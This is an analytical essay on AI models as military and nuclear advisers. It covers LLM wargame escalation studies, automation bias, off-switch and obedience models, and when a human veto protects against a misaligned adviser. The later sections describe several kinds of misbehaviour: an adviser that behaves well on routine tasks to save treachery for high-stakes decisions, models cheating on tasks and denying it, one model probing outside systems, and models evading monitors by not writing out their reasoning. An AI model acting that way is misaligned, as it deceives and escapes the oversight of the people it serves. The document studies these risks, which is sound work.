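GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Against the other two models, it lost every game without a deadline but won six out of eight with one. Payne suspects that training on human ratings had taught GPT-5.2 a restraint that the threat of certain defeat could overcome, though he can't confirm this from outside the company. The games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. Even so, a government that tested GPT-5.2 only on crises without deadlines would have badly misjudged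 how it behaves in urgent ones.

It is tempting to compare Payne's 95 percent with the 9 percent of human teams that used nuclear weapons in Schneider's harsher scenario. But each human team made one decision in that scenario, whereas Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average and had two players, which makes about 32 decisions. If each decision had an independent 9 percent chance of nuclear use, at least one side would use nuclear weapons in 95 percent of such games:

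1 − 0.91³² ≈ 0.95

This shows that the gap between the two percentages isn't evidence that the models were less cautious than people. It doesn't show that they were equally cautious, because real turns aren't independent.

### Single decisions and student games

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) avoids that problem by testing single decisions. It contains 151 scenarios, about half of them on whether to escalate a crisis and the rest on arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. Eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, recommended actions from a fixed list. Each model answered every version of every scenario five times, producing about 380,000 answers in total.

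In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers were threats. Every model recommended actual nuclear use less than 2 percent of the time, and Claude never did. These rates of actual use are well below 9 percent, but no people have answered these questions, and many of the scenarios may be milder than Schneider's harsher one.

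The models' advice also depended on which country they were advising. On average, they recommended a nuclear option 31 percent of the time for North Korea and 10 percent for the United States, even when the rest of the scenario was identical. This difference might reflect prejudice, or it might be sensible because some states rely more on nuclear threats than others.

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared models directly with people, though the people were business students. The students had played governments and other organisations in four simulated crises, involving the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and an American wildfire. Six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3, received the same briefings and lists of actions. Depending on the model, they made the same choice as the students 25 to 54 percent of the time in the first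 round and 16 to 33 percent in the second.

Each choice had between three and six options, so picking at random would match the students about 17 to 33 percent of the time. By the second round, the models agreed with the students about that often. The study doesn't report how often two groups of students would have agreed with each other, so the low agreement may not mean that the models behaved differently from people.

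Both the students and the models chose harsher actions in the second round, but the students escalated less. The models' explanations mostly cited stability and cooperation, even as their choices became more severe. A leader who judged the advice by its tone could easily underestimate how aggressive it was.

### Asking in Japanese

A model's advice can also depend on the language of the question. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tested nine models on one decision in a fictional contest between two countries. Only the country the model advised had nuclear weapons, so launching them guaranteed victory without risk of retaliation. The instructions said the country's leaders expected to win, and did not mention civilians or ethics.

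When the country was already winning and had no need to launch, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still recommended launching in 40 percent of the English runs but in none of the Japanese ones. When the two sides were level, it recommended launching in 93 percent of the English runs and 17 percent of the Japanese ones. When launching was the only way to win, the language made little difference. Two other Claude models and Gemini 3.1 Pro also recommended launching less often in Japanese. The other five models, including GPT-5.2, recommended it in most runs in both languages.

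The language the model reasoned in seems to matter more than the language of the question. When Touchent gave Claude Sonnet the English question about the country that was already winning, with no instruction about which language to reason in, it launched 40 percent of the time. It launched 93 percent of the time when he told it to reason in English, and 37 percent when he told it to reason in Japanese.

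Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons focuses on their victims, and that models learn this association in training. Claude did mention moral consequences more often when it reasoned in Japanese. But Japan's history can't be the whole explanation, because French also reduced Claude Sonnet's launches to zero when its side was already winning, while raising Gemini's from 53 percent to 100 percent.

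### Do the games cause the escalation?

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object that games between models show how models behave, not how people would fight a nuclear war. This is a serious problem for anyone using a model to predict what an enemy general will do, but it matters less to a leader with an AI adviser, because the leader wants to know how models behave.

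Panda and Reddie also doubt that the escalation reveals much about strategy. The famous books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons to deter their enemies. Officials express their doubts in private, where models can't learn from them. A model trained on the public record might therefore treat nuclear threats as more normal than they are.

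League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect that escalation comes from the design of the games instead. They had AI players run two nuclear-armed countries with a long-standing border dispute. The players could write their own moves and set their own aims, and they avoided war. They avoided it again when one side was given new tactical nuclear weapons. But when League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the game escalated to nuclear use.

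The researchers ran each version only a few times, and they don't know whether the earlier games stayed peaceful because of the free choice of moves or the free choice of aims. Even if it was the choice of aims, leaders would still have reason to worry, because a real leader would give his adviser an aim. He might well ask how to settle a border dispute on his own terms and forget to add that he would rather lose the territory than start a nuclear war.

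Fixed lists of actions can also force a model to recommend something it would not have suggested itself. Jensen and colleagues repeated a sample of their questions with "None of the above" as an extra option. The models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about escalation, usually to combine the listed actions or attach conditions to them. They chose it in 14 of 24 answers about arms control, each time proposing to cooperate if certain conditions were met. The lists distorted the models' advice, though apparently more on arms control than on escalation. Payne's list included eight concessions, so it can't be the reason his models never made any.

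Elbaum and Panter think users can control much of the escalation. They repeated a version of Rivera's experiment with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. When they told it to write down how it might de-escalate before it acted, its average escalation score fell by 57 percent and it stopped using nuclear weapons. They also lowered the model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, from 1 to nearly zero. This alone reduced the score by 48 percent. They conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security work are premature.

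They tested only one small model, and they didn't measure whether its countries achieved their aims. Advice that leads to less escalation isn't always better. In Payne's games without deadlines, GPT-5.2 was restrained and its opponents exploited its restraint. Instructions can also have surprising effects. In Lamparth's game, GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often when its briefing included the president's priorities, although one of them was to avoid escalation. The first priority was to protect American lives, so the model may have been following the instructions in a way the president would not have wanted.

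The results may also be out of date. Researchers have tested models newer than those of 2024, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, but none of these studies covers Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra, which did well on the physics calculations. The studies also can't show whether models are becoming more or less aggressive, because they used different games.

### When the adviser disagrees with people, or with itself

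If a model recommends a nuclear threat in a crisis where experienced officials would not make one, the officials may be too timid or the model too aggressive. A wargame can't establish which, because nobody finds out what would really have happened. The model's score can't establish it either. In Payne's games, a model could win by frightening its opponent with nuclear weapons, but a leader who cares more about avoiding nuclear war than about holding territory would not consider that good advice.

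A superhuman adviser has to disagree with officials sometimes, as AlphaGo disagreed with expert Go players on move 37. A leader therefore has better grounds to object when the advice breaks a rule he means to keep than when it only differs from what officials recommend. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) reports 90 simulated crises run with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. All three models attacked civilian targets, which the laws of war forbid. Llama chose an average of 3.47 such strikes per simulation and Gemini chose 0.90. A leader can veto such a strike without knowing what a human general would have recommended, because he can enforce a limit on the adviser without disputing its forecast.

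A leader also has reason to question an adviser that contradicts itself. In the escalation part of the Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark, models gave the same answer all five times on only 43 percent of the prompts, ranging from 25 percent for DeepSeek to 72 percent for Gemini. The crisis and the wording were the same in all five runs, which differed only in the order of the options and in the randomness with which models normally choose their words.

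Giving the same answer five times is a demanding standard. A model that gave its favourite answer 85 percent of the time would meet it on only about 44 percent of prompts. Jensen and colleagues didn't ask any people the same questions five times, so human experts might be inconsistent too. Some inconsistency is harmless, because two options may be about equally good. But on 24 percent of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. On 11 percent, its answers included both a nuclear option and no escalation.

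A model can answer the same question differently each time, so rejecting one answer may not amount to overruling the adviser. In 78 percent of the cases where DeepSeek recommended a nuclear option, at least one of its other four answers to the same prompt was non-nuclear. A leader who asked once and rejected the nuclear threat would seem to be overriding the adviser, but he might be doing what it would have recommended if asked again. Before he treats a recommendation as the adviser's considered judgment, his staff should put the same question to several fresh copies of it, with the options in a different order and perhaps in another language. If the answers differ, he can ask what assumptions about the enemy each one rests on, and he has good reason to put off anything irreversible until he knows.

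Consistency is weaker evidence of good advice than it seems. Gemini was the most consistent model on the escalation prompts, but it also recommended nuclear use most often. League and Dawson compare repeated runs of one model to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale. In their Napoleonic wargames, the AI players always had France invade Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. Napoleon would have been right to overrule an adviser like that, even though it would have passed any test of consistency.

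## Do decision-makers overrule machines too often or too seldom?

A leader who can overrule a machine can make two kinds of mistakes, which psychologists call automation bias and algorithm aversion. Automation bias is following the machine's advice despite good evidence against it. Algorithm aversion is abandoning the machine after seeing it make a mistake, even though it makes fewer mistakes than people do.

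Automation bias can also make people miss things. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, some people using software that warns of dangerous prescriptions acted on alerts that were wrong, and some overlooked errors because no alert appeared. But when the alerts were correct, prescribing errors fell sharply. A leader can make both kinds of mistake. For example, if his adviser never mentions that an ally might leave the war, he may not think to ask.

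### Before and after people see a mistake

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to choose whether their pay would depend on an algorithm's forecasts or a person's. Participants who had seen the algorithm make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the person. They lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who made the same mistake. A cabinet might likewise stop using an AI adviser after a defeat for which it would have forgiven a general.

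*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, by the same three researchers, reports that people will use an algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. A leader who could not override a machine's advice might refuse it altogether. The right to override might therefore improve his decisions even if most of his overrides are mistakes, as long as they are small.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found something that looks like the opposite of aversion. They asked people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, showed them some advice and let them revise the guess. Everyone saw the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound too low. Some people read that it came from an algorithm, and others that it came from earlier participants. The researchers then measured how far each person moved towards it:

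weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess)

People who thought the advice came from an algorithm moved their guesses an average of 45 percent of the way toward it, compared with 30 percent for those who thought it came from other people. A 45 percent shift means that someone who first guessed 143 pounds and was advised 163 would settle on 152. Predictions about hit songs and romantic attraction gave similar results. When Logg and colleagues asked other researchers to predict the attraction result, those researchers expected, on average, that people would trust the algorithm less than they trusted other people.

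These findings are compatible with Dietvorst's. Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm fail, and in Dietvorst's experiments, people who hadn't seen the algorithm perform either preferred it or were indifferent. People are also less likely to choose an algorithm when the alternative is their own judgment. In another of Logg's experiments, 88 percent of people chose to be paid according to an algorithm's estimate rather than another participant's, but only 66 percent chose it over their own.

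People who prefer algorithmic advice to human advice still tend to give it too little weight. Logg and colleagues told some participants that an algorithm's advice was based on 314 people's estimates. The participants should have replaced their own guesses with the algorithm's, but they moved only about a third of the way toward it.

The experiment most relevant to governments tested 70 American national security professionals, most of them government employees or contractors. They forecast Tesla's sales, sanctions over a cyberattack, and whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union by a certain date. They gave little weight to advice from any source. When the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than those of people recruited online, who gave it more weight. Three questions are too few to show how much accuracy such professionals usually lose,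 and the advice on the cyberattack question was badly wrong. But the result suggests that experience can make people worse at taking advice.

### Following a machine to avoid blame

Decision-makers may also follow a machine to avoid blame, as Echevarria expected politicians to do. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) studied bail judges in Kentucky, who could already see an algorithm's prediction of whether a defendant would miss court or be rearrested. In June 2011 a new policy added a recommendation to release defendants without requiring money if their risk scores were low or moderate. The method of calculating the scores stayed the same, so the recommendation contained no new information about any defendant.

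The judges nevertheless became much more lenient towards these defendants. Part of the change came from judges who began considering the scores only when the policy required it. After allowing for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in cases just below the high-risk cut-off. This is probably because a judge who follows a recommendation can share the blame with its designers if the defendant commits a crime. The results fit that explanation but aren't direct evidence of the judges' motives.

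Elections may strengthen this motive. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed. The judges may have been afraid to release anyone before an election, whatever the algorithm recommended. If so, a president might defer to an adviser that recommends a popular air strike but not to one that recommends an unpopular ceasefire.

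Following a machine to avoid blame doesn't always make decisions worse. It would probably have helped most of the judges in the earlier bail study by Angelova and colleagues, since 90 percent of them did worse than the algorithm. But it doesn't help a leader recognise when the machine is wrong.

### Experiments with military tasks

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn tested how people use advice in a simple military task. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile within seven or ten seconds. In most rounds, participants then saw a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

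People with the least background in AI changed their answers after its advice about 20 percent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 percent among people who knew somewhat more, then fell to 16 percent among those who knew most. A little knowledge of AI seems to make people rely on it most. But these rates include changes from wrong to right and from right to wrong, so a lower rate isn't necessarily better. People who knew more may also have used the advice better. Among those who had done badly in the practice rounds, the share of changes that were correct rose from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent as their background in AI increased.

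*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 people of similar age and education who did the same task in the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against the picture, the cadets followed wrong AI advice about 8 percent of the time and the others about 18 percent.

West Point teaches its cadets about AI, which may explain the difference. The cadets were also better at identifying aircraft, but the difference remained after the researchers allowed for that. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now" (*West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*, 2026).

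Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, which would make aversion far more common than automation bias. That figure is probably much too high. They counted about as many trials as there were easy rounds with AI advice, so the "rejections" seem to include rounds in which someone had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it.

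### What staff officers did in wargames

Wilcox and Metcalf describe officers using AI on more complicated problems. In a game at the US Army War College on 18 July 2025, one team could consult Donovan, a system running GPT-4o on a classified network. The organisers at first discouraged its use because of problems in an earlier experiment. As soon as they allowed it, the team asked Donovan for solutions. Donovan produced a plan that looked sound but did not account for limits on resources, and the team built its thinking around that plan.

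After about thirty minutes the players realised that the plan would not work. One of them still defended it, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf think the delay nearly cost the team the game. But the officers did find the mistake, and a confident colonel with a bad plan might have misled them for just as long.

Another exercise that month shows how people can miss something a machine doesn't mention. Army strategists had to propose an American response to a Chinese cyberattack. Their final proposal was far less aggressive than the AI's first recommendation, so they were willing to reject its advice. But none of them considered Taiwan, which the AI never mentioned. Wilcox and Metcalf blame a basic inability of such models to reason about unfamiliar situations. That goes well beyond their evidence, since GPT-4o is an old model and the strategists missed Taiwan too. Wilcox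 and Metcalf themselves call the evidence from both games anecdotal.

### Patriot, Vincennes and Petrov

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries twice shot down friendly aircraft, killing three people. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, explain that after identifying a target, the Patriot system could either fire without human action or wait for a person to order the shot. The Army preferred the automatic mode because it was faster. The Army also trained crews with rote drills rather than practice in judgment, and the system's success in the 1991 Gulf War had given them confidence in it. According to an account the paper quotes, the crews learned "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question".

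In some of the Patriot's friendly-fire incidents that year, the system required human approval to fire, and an operator approved the mistaken shot. The operator could have vetoed it but had little training in deciding when to do so.

The US Navy made the opposite choice with Aegis, a similar air-defence system, and trained its crews to rely on their own judgment. On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian boats when its Aegis system correctly identified a climbing civilian airliner. The crew reported a descending military aircraft and shot it down, killing nearly 300 people. Under extreme stress, they seem to have failed to take in what the system showed them. They may not have distrusted it, although the incident is sometimes given as an example of algorithm aversion.

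Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, is the best-known example of someone who was right to reject a machine's warning. On 26 September 1983 the satellite system he was monitoring reported that the United States had launched five missiles. He told his superiors it was a false alarm, although he wasn't certain. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. The system was also new, and no other sensor had confirmed the launches. Sunlight reflected from clouds had apparently triggered the alarm.

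Petrov is famous because he was right, so his case is weak evidence of how often such doubts are justified. But he had a specific reason for doubt, and a mistaken report of an attack could have started a nuclear war. The satellites also had no long record of success to make him trust them, whereas the Patriot crews were using a system already famous for a victory.

Discouraging overrides in advance is safer for some tasks. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives the example of F/A-18 pilots taking off from aircraft carriers. The Navy tells them to keep their hands off the control stick during the catapult launch, because the computer sets the angle of the aircraft and manual corrections make a crash more likely. The Navy can justify this rule because it has watched a great many similar launches, but a head of government has no comparable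 record of wars.

### Checking targets and checking strategy

AI has made it much faster to find and approve targets. The American military's Maven Smart System combines images and other data to identify them. In their West Point paper, Kahn and colleagues write that an Army corps using Maven needed twenty people to match a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that relied on more than two thousand. In the 2026 war against Iran, Maven reportedly brought information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. Kahn and colleagues say AI was a key part of how the United States attacked thousands of targets in a short time.

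It's hard to check targets carefully at that speed. One officer approving 1,000 targets in 24 hours without a break would have 86 seconds for each. Twenty officers sharing the work would have about 29 minutes per target. These averages can mislead, because staff may examine fixed targets such as air bases long before a war starts. But moving targets can't all be checked that early, and old information is most dangerous for them.

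Witnesses told Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The Patriot incidents support this concern. Approval is a weak safeguard if the person giving it lacks the time, information or training to refuse.

Leaders usually have much longer to consider strategic advice. Kennedy had several days to choose between an air strike and a blockade. The main exception is a warning of nuclear attack, which might leave a leader only minutes. Otherwise, leaders can usually question the adviser, consult others and sleep before deciding.

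But strategic advice is harder to check, however long the leader has, because it depends on what the enemy will do. Fast targeting may also give a leader much less chance to reconsider the war while it is going on, if his forces can destroy in a day what once took them a month.

### An adviser with a long winning record

A head of government whose adviser has been right for years will probably overrule it too seldom when it is wrong. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. A leader would also want to avoid blame, as the Kentucky judges did, and would find a persuasive adviser even harder to overrule.

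The national security professionals gave advice too little weight, which is evidence on the other side. Heads of government are probably at least as sure of themselves. But the professionals were answering a survey, with advice from an algorithm they had never used. A leader who had watched an adviser outperform his generals for years would have much more reason to trust it. No experiment has tested a head of government, or an adviser with a record that long, so this is a judgment about which pressures would be stronger.

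Too much trust in a very good adviser may still do less harm than too little trust in a mediocre one. A leader who blindly follows an adviser that is wrong in two of a hundred decisions makes two mistakes, while a leader who catches half the errors of an adviser that is wrong in twenty makes at least ten. The first leader could still do more harm if one of the two mistakes led to a nuclear war.

The leader's behaviour could also change suddenly if the adviser failed badly in public. Dietvorst's experiments suggest that he might reject its advice too often from then on, even if it remained better than his generals. He might be most suspicious just after its developers had fixed the fault.

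Training might reduce automation bias. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) cites experiments in which people who encountered a system's errors during training checked its advice more carefully later. Wilcox and Metcalf similarly want planners to see models fail in training before using them in operations. Staff could give leaders exercises in which some of the machine adviser's recommendations are wrong.

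But seeing errors also makes people abandon algorithms. The staff could show the civilian leader how often his generals fail on the same problems, though some of Dietvorst's participants lost confidence in an algorithm even after watching it beat a person. Teaching him to recognize the machine adviser's errors, such as a plan that ignores limits on resources, would probably help more, because he would have something specific to check for.

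## Do overrides protect against an adviser with the wrong goals?

In the experiments on automation bias, bad advice was simply a mistake. But a superhuman adviser might also be working towards something the leader doesn't want. Its skill would then work against him, and he might want a veto even if he seldom caught its ordinary mistakes.

### Mistaken advisers and misaligned advisers

A misaligned adviser pursues aims other than the leader's, whereas a mistaken one pursues the leader's aims but sometimes gets things wrong, as the Air Force tool did when it chose an infrared weapon for a cloudy day. An adviser can become misaligned without anyone intending it. Developers train models partly by rewarding results that score well, and a model may learn to pursue the score instead of what the score was meant to measure.

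Unlike a mistaken adviser, a misaligned one might choose when to fail. A mistaken adviser's failures are unintended, even when an enemy finds a flaw and exploits it, as the program that beat KataGo did. Bad advice about a supply convoy would gain a misaligned adviser little and could lead people to replace it, so it has reason to give good advice on routine matters. It has the most to gain from bad advice on a decision that nobody can reverse, so its worst recommendations may come when the stakes are highest.

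This makes a good record much weaker evidence of loyalty than of competence. Suppose an adviser has made 1,000 routine recommendations and all of them turned out well. An adviser that failed at random 1% of the time would have about a 4 in 100,000 chance of that record, so the leader can practically rule out such a high error rate on routine matters.

Suppose he had thought there was a 10 percent chance that the adviser was misaligned. If a misaligned adviser would always behave well on routine matters, it would have the same perfect record as a loyal one, and his estimate should stay at 10 percent. If it would give itself away once in a thousand recommendations on average, it would have a 37 percent chance of a clean record, and his estimate should fall to about 4 percent. He should be reassured by the record only to the extent that a misaligned adviser would probably have slipped up by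 now.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when a machine would have reason to let a person stop it. In the paper's model, a robot wants to do what is best for a human but isn't sure what she wants. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to allow or forbid it.

Suppose the robot is a military adviser that could launch a raid by itself. By the leader's values, the raid is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3, and cancelling it is worth 0. If the adviser acts at once, the expected value is:

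0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1

If it waits for a leader who judges perfectly, he allows the good raids and stops the bad ones, which is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7. If he makes the wrong decision at rate e, waiting is worth:

7 × (1 − e) − 6 × e = 7 − 13e

Waiting is therefore better than acting if e is below 6/13, about 46 percent. Even a leader who is wrong 40 percent of the time raises the expected value from 1 to 1.8.

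That seems to be a strong argument for human overrides, but it depends on how unsure the adviser is. If the chance that the raid is good rises from 70 to 95 percent, acting at once is worth 8.5, and waiting is better only if the leader errs less than about 10 percent of the time. At 99 percent, he must err less than 2 percent of the time for waiting to be better. A superhuman adviser would often have good reason to be that sure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) similarly argues that a robot has less incentive to let a person switch it off if it is too certain of what she wants and knows she is irrational.

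It also matters which mistakes the leader makes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mostly consider a person who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. She allows an action worth U with probability

1 ÷ (1 + exp(−U/β))

where a higher β means more erratic decisions. With β at 10, a leader like this would block a good raid 27 percent of the time but allow a bad one only 12 percent of the time, and waiting would be worth 4.4. A misaligned adviser could reverse that pattern by making its worst proposals the hardest to recognise.

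Acting at once is worth 1. Waiting for a leader who approves every raid is also worth 1, so his review adds nothing. Waiting for a leader who decides by tossing a coin is worth 0.5, so his review makes things worse.

The game's main limitation is that its robot is cooperative. It accepts the off switch because the human's decision to press it is evidence that the action would be bad for her. An adviser with other aims doesn't have that reason to accept a veto. If the raid is worth +10 to the adviser regardless of how it affects the leader, any chance of a veto makes waiting worse than acting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that even a cooperative robot might disable the switch if it had another way to learn what people want, then learn their wishes that way and decide for itself.

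The game is therefore better evidence about how to build an adviser than about how to control a misaligned one. It suggests that designers should make an adviser unsure of what people want, though not so unsure that it becomes useless. A veto is still worth 7 − 13e to the leader, but a misaligned adviser would have a strong incentive to raise e.

### When obedience helps and when it hurts

A veto works only if the machine obeys it. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) calculates what people lose when a robot follows every order. In the paper's model, a person gives a series of orders and sometimes makes mistakes. An obedient robot carries out each order. Another kind of robot treats the orders as evidence of what the person wants, then does whatever seems to serve those wishes best.

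Milli and colleagues prove that if the owner sometimes errs, the ideal robot of the second kind does better than the obedient one. A robot can beat its owner's judgment only by disobeying. As it learns more about what she wants, it disobeys more often, until it follows only the orders that are right. An erratic owner has more to gain in the end, but the robot takes longer to learn from her because her orders are less reliable evidence of what she wants.

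For example, a leader might order a convoy to take a northern route when a southern one would lose fewer ships. If he cares only about losing as few ships as possible, he has made a mistake, and an adviser that sent the convoy south anyway would serve him better.

But the proof assumes that the robot's model includes everything the person might care about. If the leader chose the northern route to keep the fighting away from neutral ships, and the adviser's model doesn't include neutral ships, his order will look like a blunder to the adviser. When Milli and colleagues simulated robots whose models left out things the person cared about, the robots disobeyed too often, and some did worse than if they had always obeyed. Adding irrelevant considerations to the model did much less harm. It made the robots more obedient than necessary, but they still eventually did as well as possible.

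Milli and colleagues also found a partial remedy. The robot obeyed its first ten orders while checking whether each one made sense under its model. If too many did not, it concluded that the model was probably missing something and kept obeying. This improved the results when the model was incomplete, and did not worsen them in the long run when it was complete.

Obedience protects people from a machine that is trying to help but misunderstands what they want. Milli and colleagues conclude that machines should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but for now should err on the side of obedience. The question is still open. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) argues that a machine that always does what people ask is not useful and may be unsafe, but that people should sometimes refuse to accept a machine's disobedience.

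Microsoft has chosen obedience for the models it builds itself. Microsoft AI's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, published in September 2026, ranks human control above capability, and requires models to accept shutdown and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. The code will guide model development from 2027, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026). An adviser that followed such a code would send the convoy north. But the code only describes what Microsoft wants from its models, and a misaligned model is one that hasn't turned out as its developers wanted.

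Obedience probably does less harm in military advice than in Milli's model, where the robot can only obey or disobey. Before obeying, an adviser can point out that the southern route would save ships and ask why the leader prefers the other one.

### A veto as insurance

A veto over a misaligned adviser regularly causes small losses, because the leader blocks some good plans, but it sometimes prevents a disaster.

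Suppose 1 percent of an adviser's recommendations are treacherous, in that they serve the adviser's aims and harm the leader's. The leader blocks 30 percent of the treacherous recommendations and 10 percent of the sound ones. Out of 10,000 recommendations, he blocks 30 of the 100 treacherous ones and 990 of the 9,900 sound ones. He therefore blocks 33 sound recommendations for every treacherous one, so the veto helps only if following a treacherous recommendation does more than 33 times as much harm as blocking a sound one.

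The result changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Treacherous recommendations | Share of treacherous ones blocked | Share of sound ones blocked | The veto pays if treachery costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30% | 10% | 33 times as much |
| 0.1% | 30% | 10% | 333 times as much |
| 10% | 30% | 10% | 3 times as much |
| 1% | 30% | 1% | 3.3 times as much |
| 1% | 2% | 10% | 495 times as much |

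A leader can't control how often the adviser is treacherous, but he can block fewer sound recommendations, for example by using the veto only on a few kinds of decision. A veto gives very little protection against an adviser skilled enough to make its treacherous plans look better than its sound ones, which is the case in the last row.

A leader who vetoes a loyal adviser's plan because the stakes are high may be counting the stakes twice, since the adviser has already weighed them. This concern doesn't apply to a misaligned adviser, who has no reason to weigh the leader's losses properly.

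### Which military decisions pass the test?

Most routine decisions fail this test. Suppose that blocking a sound raid on an air base leaves the enemy with aircraft that go on to kill 50 people. With the original figures, the veto is worthwhile only if a treacherous raid would lead to more than 1,650 deaths. Few raids could do that much harm unless they started a wider war, even if the adviser sent the aircraft into a trap. Decisions about convoy routes or sharing out fuel usually fail for the same reason.

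A civilian veto over using nuclear weapons first is usually worth having. If following a treacherous recommendation to launch would lead to a million deaths, the veto is worthwhile unless blocking a sound one would lead to more than about 30,000. That could happen in a war the country was losing badly, but a state whose nuclear forces can survive an attack can usually wait without losing the ability to retaliate. A veto also tends to be worthwhile for decisions to start a war against a nuclear power or to invade territory where its troops are stationed, such as Cuba in 1962.

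The case for an override is clearest when the adviser recommends something that would give it more power, such as direct control of weapons or fewer people checking its work. Blocking a sound recommendation of this kind loses some speed, but approving one from an adviser with the wrong goals could leave the leader unable to veto anything later.

Some grave decisions fail this test. Suppose the adviser recommends evacuating an army before the enemy surrounds it. Following treacherous advice could give up a vital position, but blocking sound advice could lose the whole army. Both mistakes are terrible, so the first is unlikely to be 33 times as bad as the second. The leader may still have good reasons to reject the evacuation, but he can't justify rejecting it as insurance against a misaligned adviser.

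A misaligned adviser could also do damage in small steps. It might recommend moving one air-defence battery this week and another the next, each time for a plausible reason. No single move would pass the test, but together they could leave the capital open to attack. The leader's staff would need to review several months of the adviser's recommendations as a single plan and ask who would benefit from it.

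### What is known about the two rates

The 1 percent figure is only an illustration, since nobody has measured how often a military adviser would be treacherous. The nearest evidence comes from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It measures how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in less than 1 percent of runs, while the worst of the 20 models cheated in more than 60 percent.

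An agent that cheats to finish a task is pursuing a passing result instead of what the user wanted. This is a mild form of misalignment, since the agent isn't plotting against its user and many of these cheats would do little harm. Astra's low rate of cheating is encouraging, though it has the same weakness as any good record on ordinary tasks.

Asking the adviser whether it has cheated may not help. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. In one test, which a configuration error had made impossible to pass, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's systems. The institute says the attempt set off a security alert and did no damage.

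The other uncertain rate is the 30 percent of treacherous recommendations that the leader blocks. Developers often use a second AI system to monitor an agent's actions and written reasoning and try to stop it before it does harm. A leader's staff could monitor an adviser in the same way. But *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than the AI Security Institute had expected. For example, models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning (AI Security Institute, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

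Treacherous advice may be harder to catch than the misbehaviour in these tests. A monitor can recognise that an agent breaking into a computer is doing something forbidden. It can't as easily tell that an adviser is treacherous from a recommendation to launch a disastrous offensive, because generals have often recommended such offensives sincerely.

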